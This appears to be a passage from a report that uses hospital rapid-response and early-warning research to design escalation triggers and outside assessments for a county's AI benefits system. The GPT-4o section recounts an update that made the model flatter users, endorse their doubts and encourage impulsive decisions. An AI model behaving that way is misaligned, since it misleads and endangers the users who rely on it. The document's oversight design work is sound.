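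*Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the protocol for a later trial, interprets MERIT differently, reporting that staff referred about 90% of qualifying patients to intensive care teams in both groups of hospitals. Both figures could be right, because a ward doctor can phone the intensive care unit without calling the emergency team. The protocol adds that fewer than half of the patients who urgently needed intensive care had met the criteria, so staff who followed the criteria perfectly would still have missed many of them.

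MERIT is weak evidence that emergency teams don't work. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult than anticipated*, explain that bad outcomes were rarer and varied more between hospitals than the researchers had expected, so detecting a 30% improvement would have taken more than 100 hospitals. Organised reminders to staff also stopped the day the six-month count began. The trial is better evidence that training and a list of calling criteria on a badge don't reliably produce calls.

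A later analysis of the same trial looks more encouraging. *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* (Chen, Bellomo and colleagues, 2009) found that each 10% rise in the share of calls that came early was associated with about two fewer unexpected cardiac arrests per 10,000 admissions. However, it defined an early call as one not associated with a cardiac arrest or death, so the early share partly depends on the number of arrests. Suppose two hospitals each make 80 early calls, and one also makes 20 calls for arrests while the other makes 40. Their early shares are 80% and 67%, although their staff called early equally often.

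### Early warning scores

Many hospitals now use a score instead of a list of separate signs. England's National Early Warning Score adds up points for measurements such as breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature, and a total of 5 or more should normally prompt an urgent review. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* (Scott, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of whether using the score helps patients. Across 11 of those studies combined, the odds of dying in hospital were 21% lower with the score, but the reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low.

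Seventeen of the 20 studies only compared a hospital before and after it adopted the score, and MERIT shows why that is risky. During the trial, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell across the hospitals taken together, including those without a new team. A before-and-after study could have attributed to the team an improvement that was happening anyway.

Opinion has still moved in favour of rapid response systems, and *Exploring modifications to rapid response systems in Norwegian hospital units* describes increasing evidence that they reduce deaths and cardiac arrests. They may also need years to work. *Reduction in omission events after implementing a Rapid Response System* reviewed deaths in one surgical department between 2010 and 2019. Among the patients who died, the share for whom staff had missed a step, such as checking vital signs or moving the patient to intensive care in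 time, fell from 40% to 20% and then to 11%. This is also a before-and-after comparison, but a county that judged its triggers after six months might give up too soon.

Telling someone about the signs doesn't guarantee a response either, so an alert needs to go to someone who has to do something specific. In *Responding to medical emergencies*, Bucknall, Jones and colleagues (2013) checked 1,688 patients in ten hospitals that already had emergency teams. They found 55 who met the calling criteria and told the ward manager about each one, but the emergency teams reviewed none of them within 30 minutes. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* summarises a randomised trial with 19,116 patients in one American hospital, in which real-time alerts to the nurse manager made no difference to deaths or transfers to intensive care.

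### Letting patients and families call

Martha Mills died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after hospital staff failed to act on her family's concerns. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Under Martha's Rule, which the English health service began introducing in 2024, patients, families and staff can phone for an urgent review if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. Staff must also ask patients and families about the patient's condition at least once a day.

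Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports more than 19,000 calls to Martha's Rule helplines between September 2024 and July 2026, with a record 1,678 in July. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) gives more detailed figures up to February 2026. Of 12,301 calls, 4,047 helped identify a deteriorating patient. Doctors changed the treatment of 2,310 patients, and 524 of them, about one for every 23 calls, moved to a higher level of care in what NHS England calls potentially life-saving interventions.

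Hospital staff made 1,781 of the calls, and 61% of those concerned a deteriorating patient. Subtracting the staff calls from the totals leaves 10,520 calls from patients and families, 28% of which concerned a deteriorating patient. Patients and families were right about deterioration less often than staff, but they made nearly three times as many calls about deteriorating patients. Many of the remaining calls also exposed real problems, such as late medication.

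There is no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 524 patients would have moved to a higher level of care without a call. A three-year national evaluation started in July 2026. The scheme also reaches people unevenly. In a survey of 2,047 people, 32% had heard of it, and people with higher education were four times as likely to know of it. An interim evaluation found barriers for isolated people, people with cognitive impairments and people who have difficulty with the language.

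### What carries over to AI

The county should expect people to miss or ignore some of its triggers, even if everyone has read the plan. It also has good reason to give claimants their own way to call. Every decision letter could carry a phone number for the county auditor's office and a sentence in each main local language inviting people to report a decision that makes no sense. The auditor's staff should answer the calls, because a claimant who has just argued with the benefits office may not want to talk to the same people again.

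The hospital comparison is weaker on cost and speed. A hospital team can reach a bed in minutes, and the nurse who calls doesn't have to find the money for it. An outside assessment might cost the county $40,000 and take weeks, so the director has more reason to hesitate. One remedy is to start with half a day of the assessor's time, which is enough to look at the records and say whether a full assessment is worthwhile. At the invented rate of $1,000 a day, that costs $500.

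Families also see a patient change over hours, while a claimant sees one letter. Researchers have tested early warning scores against the outcomes of many patients, but nobody has tested a county's count of serious errors that way. A missed trigger in the county does leave a record, though, and someone who checks the log a week later can often still act on it, whereas a nurse who misses a falling blood pressure may not get another chance to act.

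### When good figures outvote a worry

OpenAI has described a case in which people noticed a fault in a model update before release and the company released it anyway. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

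In a review published on 2 May, OpenAI said that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and so no figure to support their unease. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

People tend to like flattery, so the fault may have partly caused the users' approval. Similarly, if an update makes the county's benefits system refuse more valid claims, spending falls and the office may look more efficient. The director should therefore ask whether a fault could have produced each favourable figure.

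Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if user trials looked good, and that testers' impressions could be enough to block one. It planned to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on checks, and add an optional early phase in which some users could try a model and comment. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had said little about this one because it expected the effect to be small.

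These changes are sensible, but they leave the decision with the company that wants to release the model. OpenAI's review also doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so an outsider can't tell how many good releases a stricter rule would delay. A delay would do the county little harm, so it can use a stricter rule. If a caseworker raises a written concern about a planned update, the office could postpone the update until someone outside the buying team has replied in writing. MERIT's criteria similarly let staff call the medical emergency team if they were seriously worried, even if every measurement was normal.

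### Alarms that people stop answering

In a busy hospital, the early warning score can produce more than 35 alerts per 100 patient-days, or over ten a day on a full 30-bed ward. In *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues (2024) examined 35,991 sets of measurements that staff at a Nottingham hospital took on evenings, nights and weekends. A quarter of them reached the threshold score of 5, and only 6.5% of those led to an urgent medical review.

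Staff didn't necessarily neglect the other 93.5%, since many of the high scores probably came from repeated measurements of patients who already had a treatment plan. But Gonem and colleagues warn that filtering so many alerts is a large mental burden and can lead to alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each alarm because most of them need no action.

About six in seven of the county trigger's alarms would be false, so its staff could easily react the same way. In the earlier example of 1,000 counties with such a system, 20 had a serious fault, and the trigger fired for 16 of them. If directors answered only 30% of alarms, about five of the 20 faults would get an assessment. A stricter trigger might fire for only 12, but if directors answered 90% of its alarms because they were rarer, about 11 faults would get one. The 90% is a guess, and the 30% comes from a very different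 setting. Still, the director should judge a trigger by how many faults lead to a call, which depends on how staff respond to alarms as well as on the trigger's accuracy.

The $500 first look may work better than a stricter trigger, because directors are more likely to respond to an alarm when doing so costs little. If they responded to 90% of the original alarms, about 14 of the 20 faults would get at least a first look.

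It also helps to let an experienced person filter alarms, as Nottingham's senior nurses do, provided they record why they dismiss each one. The filter shouldn't apply to calls that staff make on their own judgment. In Nottingham, 14.7% of urgent reviews followed scores below the threshold. Reviews at a score of exactly 5 changed the patient's treatment only 38% of the time, compared with 57.6% for all reviews. Gonem and colleagues suggest that staff often requested those reviews because of the protocol, without being especially worried about the patient.

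### Thresholds that never fire

Someone who finds alarms inconvenient can raise the threshold or, less obviously, change what counts towards it. Suppose a county calls an assessor after six serious errors in a week, and there are seven one week. A manager suggests leaving out errors that the office repays within 30 days, which reduces the count to four. The manager may sincerely think those errors are minor, but the claimants still went without the money, and the county no longer calls an assessor.

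An office can also lower the count by sampling easier claims, recording complaints as "queries", or waiting for an appeal decision before logging an error. Each change can be made honestly and may have a reasonable explanation, so a director who wants the count to stay low should not be the one to approve it.

The county auditor could approve changes instead, provided that a new rule never applies to results someone has already seen and the office keeps the old count alongside the new one for three months. The auditor can also test the new rule on past records. If the old rule caught two real faults last year and the new one would have missed both, the office needs a very good reason for the change.

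A drill tests whether the trigger works. Once a year, the auditor adds six invented errors to a week's complaints log and checks whether the count rises, the director hears about it and somebody phones the assessor. The assessor, but not the office, should know about the drill beforehand.

### Events that only the developer can see

Outsiders cannot see several of the triggers that Charnock and colleagues suggest for reviews of AI developers, such as a large gain in a model's capabilities, a change in how the company monitors its AI agents, or evidence that a safety control has failed. Outside evaluators learn of these events only if the developer reports them, and even then the two sides may disagree about whether an event calls for a review.

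The county may know less than the vendor, because the vendor may not pass on what the developer tells it. Even an honest vendor may think a change is too small to mention, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. The contract should therefore require the vendor to report facts and let the county decide whether they justify calling for an outside assessment.

The vendor can also sign a short monthly statement that gives the model version, the system's permissions and any serious faults, or "none" if there were none. Without this statement, a director who receives no notice can't tell whether there was nothing to report or the vendor forgot to report it. A missing statement triggers a call for an outside assessment, and a false one is a breach of contract.

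The county also needs evidence that doesn't pass through the vendor. According to *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients*, hospitals mostly depend on individual bedside staff to call for help, while other high-risk industries build in a second route in case one fails. The county already has two such routes, the monthly rerun of saved claims and the IT department's records of new permissions, but neither would reveal a failed safety control at the developer, so the county has to rely on what embedded evaluators publish to learn of one.

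### Alarms that come after the harm

When a successful appeal triggers an outside assessment, someone has already been harmed. If appeals take eight weeks to decide and a bad update adds 32 serious errors a month, about 59 claimants will have lost money before the office decides the first appeal. The county should keep such triggers, since they are often the strongest evidence of a fault, but it should pair each one with another that takes effect sooner.

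| Trigger that fires after harm | Earlier sign to watch for |
|---|---|
| A claimant wins an appeal | Caseworkers overrule the same kind of recommendation three times in a week |
| Another county reports a serious fault | The saved claims give different results after an update |
| Private records reach the wrong person | The system gains access to a new database or mailbox |
| A claimant reports an email that no caseworker sent | The mail server's records and the system's log disagree |

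Earlier signs produce more false alarms. Three overrulings in a week may only mean that a new caseworker is cautious, so the first response can be mild, such as having a second caseworker examine the three claims the same day.

### Fear of making the call

*Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* (O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 studies from seven countries, with 599 interviewees, on why hospital staff don't call for help when the rules tell them to. The reasons included fear, hierarchy, conflict between colleagues, overconfidence, lack of confidence, and the way the emergency team treated people who called it. Staff were more willing to call when they felt they had permission, when responsibility was clear, and when they had support.

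Interviews can't show how much each reason matters, but the staff calls under Martha's Rule suggest that hierarchy is a real obstacle. Nurses and doctors can already ask a colleague for help, yet they phoned the helpline 1,781 times in 18 months.

In the county, a caseworker may worry about annoying the director who bought the system. The plan should let any caseworker take a concern to the county auditor, who can call the assessor without the director's consent. The director may also be afraid to call, since it can look like admitting the purchase was a mistake. If the county paid for assessments from a central budget, the director would have one less reason to delay, because they would no longer have to choose between an assessor and overtime for caseworkers.

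How the office treats the first false alarm will probably matter more than anything in the plan. Other staff are more likely to call if the director thanks the caseworker who raised it and tells them what the assessor found, but they may not call if a manager jokes about the wasted $500 at the next meeting.

A call also has to reach someone who must respond. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer make one senior employee formally accountable for evaluators' findings, take serious or unresolved concerns to its board, and publish what it intends to do. The county can do the same on a smaller scale by naming the person who must answer each finding and sending any finding still unanswered after ten working days to the county executive.

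### Signs that the scheme is failing

The county auditor can check the scheme every three months using the log of triggers, calls and overrides (decisions not to take the step that a trigger requires).

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No calls in a year | Thresholds too high, or nobody is counting | Run a drill and apply the thresholds to last year's records |
| Repeated overrides without written reasons | Staff regard the alarms as noise, or someone is protecting the system | Have the auditor decide the next alarm |
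| The same reason for every override, such as "known issue" | The list of known failures has become an excuse | Check five of the cases against the vendor's actual list |
| A threshold changes soon after a near miss | Someone is adjusting the rule to fit the results | Restore the old rule until the auditor has reviewed the change |
| Every call follows a complaint, an appeal or a news story | The earlier signs don't work | Find out what the office could have seen first |
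| No caseworker has ever raised a concern | Fear, or staff don't know that they can | Ask several caseworkers privately whom they would call |
| The vendor reports no changes, but the saved claims give new results | Missing notices | Demand the version history and call the assessor if it doesn't explain the results |
| The gap between trigger and call keeps growing | The director is waiting for more certainty | Let the auditor make the call once the deadline passes |

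The auditor can estimate how surprising a year without calls is. If the county set its thresholds to produce about three false alarms a year, and the alarms are independent, the chance of a year with none is *e*^−3, or about 5%, so a year without calls would be good reason to suspect that the counting has stopped. If the thresholds should produce only one false alarm a year, the chance is 37%, and a year without any means little until a drill has shown that the triggers still work.

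Overrides are easier to judge because each one should have a name, a date and a reason. The plan can require the auditor to call the assessor directly after two overrides in a row without a written reason. The director may have had good reasons both times, but the rule is still fair because writing them down takes only five minutes.
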